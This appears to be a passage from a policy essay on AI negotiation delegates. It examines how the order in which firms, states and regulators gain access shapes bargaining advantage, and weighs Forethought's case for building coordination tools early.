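In Rana's results, two people with AI gain 184 between them, or about 92 each, for every 100 that two people without AI gain. When only one person has AI, that person takes about 60% of the total. They would gain more by keeping the other without AI only if one-sided use raised the total above roughly 154, and it is unclear from the published figures whether it does.

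In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded chips in groups of three, with AI available as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. Everyone in a group could use the same kind of help, and groups gained the most with delegates. Earlier players of the game limited their joint gains by making cautious trades that seemed fair, such as one chip for one chip.

AI delegates can waste value too. Those in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment agreed 98.9% of the time, but took almost three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available value, depending on how patient the delegates were. If a delay wasted a quarter of the cannery's 100 million dollar income, Arden would get 48.75 million dollars from a 65% share of the rest. If a better counterpart removed that delay, Arden would get 50 million dollars from an even split.

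But Arden can do better than share equally. It could give Calder a delegate good enough to create most of the extra value and keep a stronger one to bargain for a larger share. If the total rises to 184 and Arden still takes 65%, it gets about 120, compared with 92 under equal access. The leader therefore has a reason to share tools that need a counterparty, but also to share a weaker version. Some tools don't need a counterpart. For example, Arden gains more from a program that infers Calder's reservation price if Calder has no such program.

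### A lead of three months

If Calder's delegates were always three months behind Arden's, the lag would often be too short to matter in treaty negotiations, which can take years. Cambodia, for example, joined the WTO almost ten years after it applied. An AI advantage that lasted only a few months would not have much effect on such a deal unless it came just before the main terms were settled.

Commercial deals can be made much more quickly. If most fish buyers sign exclusive five-year contracts in one quarter, the dealer with the best AI delegate that quarter could keep those customers until the contracts expire. AI delegates may make this more common by negotiating long contracts in minutes. A lead is more dangerous the longer it lasts relative to the time needed to make a deal, and the longer that deal binds.

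Slow adoption can also make a short lag longer. If Calder's foreign ministry takes three years to approve a new system, it negotiates with three-year-old AI no matter how quickly the latest model becomes available. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses. And if AI progress speeds up, a three-month lag could leave a model much further behind the best one than it does today.

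### Firms, states and regulators in different orders

Calder can know that Arden leads without knowing how Arden will treat it, since Arden can provide patrols for free or charge for them. WTO members showed restraint toward the poorest applicants but pressed middle-income ones hard. A leader's behaviour seems to depend on what it wants from others and how easily they can refuse. The order of access can change both, so it is a better guide to who will be exposed than to whether the leader will exploit them.

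A firm with the first good delegates will often earn more by selling them than by keeping them for itself. Its customers then get access quickly, though they depend on the seller. The danger is greater if the firm also competes with its customers, because it can reserve its best system for its own negotiations. Competition from rival developers limits how long it can keep that advantage.

Among the sequences considered here, one state getting the tools well ahead of all others looks the most dangerous. A state can forbid sales that a firm would want to make, and it has more ways than a firm to make waiting worse for those without the tools. If that state shares the tools with an alliance, members that hold their own copies can push back, but outsiders may be worse off because each applicant would have to satisfy many members with different demands, as at the WTO. A founding treaty could reduce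 this danger by fixing the terms of entry before anyone knows who will apply.

If two rival states get the tools at the same time, neither gains much advantage, and they can use the tools to check each other's promises. But they can also use them to settle their quarrel at a third state's expense. Arden and an equally strong neighbour, for example, might peacefully divide the waters that Calder fishes. The pairs in Rana's experiment increased their joint gains, but the experiment included no outsiders who could lose.

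Giving the tools to weaker parties like Borey and Calder first would offset some existing advantages, though Arden could probably buy the same tools soon afterwards. Borey and Calder would need to use their head start for something that lasts. They might agree on a common position and promise not to sign separate deals with Arden. That agreement would still help them once Arden's delegates were as good as theirs.

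Regulators could use early access to test pricing agents for collusion or mediators for bias before anyone relies on them. This is the most promising use of staged release, provided the regulator answers to the people it is meant to protect. A government given a new negotiating model to inspect might otherwise use it in its own trade talks. Many regulators would also need money and staff to make use of early access.

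### Forethought's case for building early

Forethought wants people to build carefully chosen coordination tools early and make them widely available. It thinks these tools are so useful that someone will almost inevitably build them anyway, with less thought about misuse and less effort to spread them. It expects that, by default, the tools will help wealthy actors most, partly because good negotiation and facilitation could take a lot of computing power. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to adopt them than governments or whole societies do.

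The paper recommends starting soon, developing the tools openly so that people have time to trust them, publishing tests of how well the tools work, and concentrating on uses that would otherwise lag, such as diplomacy and coordination within and between very large groups. This is a better plan than speeding up every coordination tool and hoping that the benefits spread.

But building a tool early can conflict with spreading it widely. Suppose rich firms would otherwise get a negotiating tool in 2029 and small ones in 2031. A project that moves these dates to 2027 and 2030 gives everyone the tool sooner, but lengthens the gap from two years to three. If each year of the gap costs a small firm 15 million dollars, its loss from unequal access rises from 30 million to 45 million. The firm might still be better off if an extra year with the tool is worth more than the added 15 million. Funders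 should therefore consider when the last important users will get a tool, as well as when the first will.

The argument from inevitability also depends on early choices having lasting effects. If someone will build the tools anyway, building them first does lasting good only if early versions shape later ones, for example by setting standards or expectations about who should have access. The order-of-access argument depends on much the same assumption, that an early leader's rules will last. If later competition would undo early choices, there is less reason to worry about the leader, but also less reason to expect much from Forethought's plan.

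Which tool people get probably matters more than when they get it. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation or widely available charter tech. Everyone in a discussion can see what a transparent facilitator does, and a loophole that all parties can find is hard for one of them to exploit quietly. Confidential monitoring is riskier. It may also take a large investment before it works, and its benefits would be spread too widely for any one company to collect, so Forethought thinks governments or philanthropists need to fund it. They could require that every party to an agreement receive the monitor on the same day, with the same right to inspect it.
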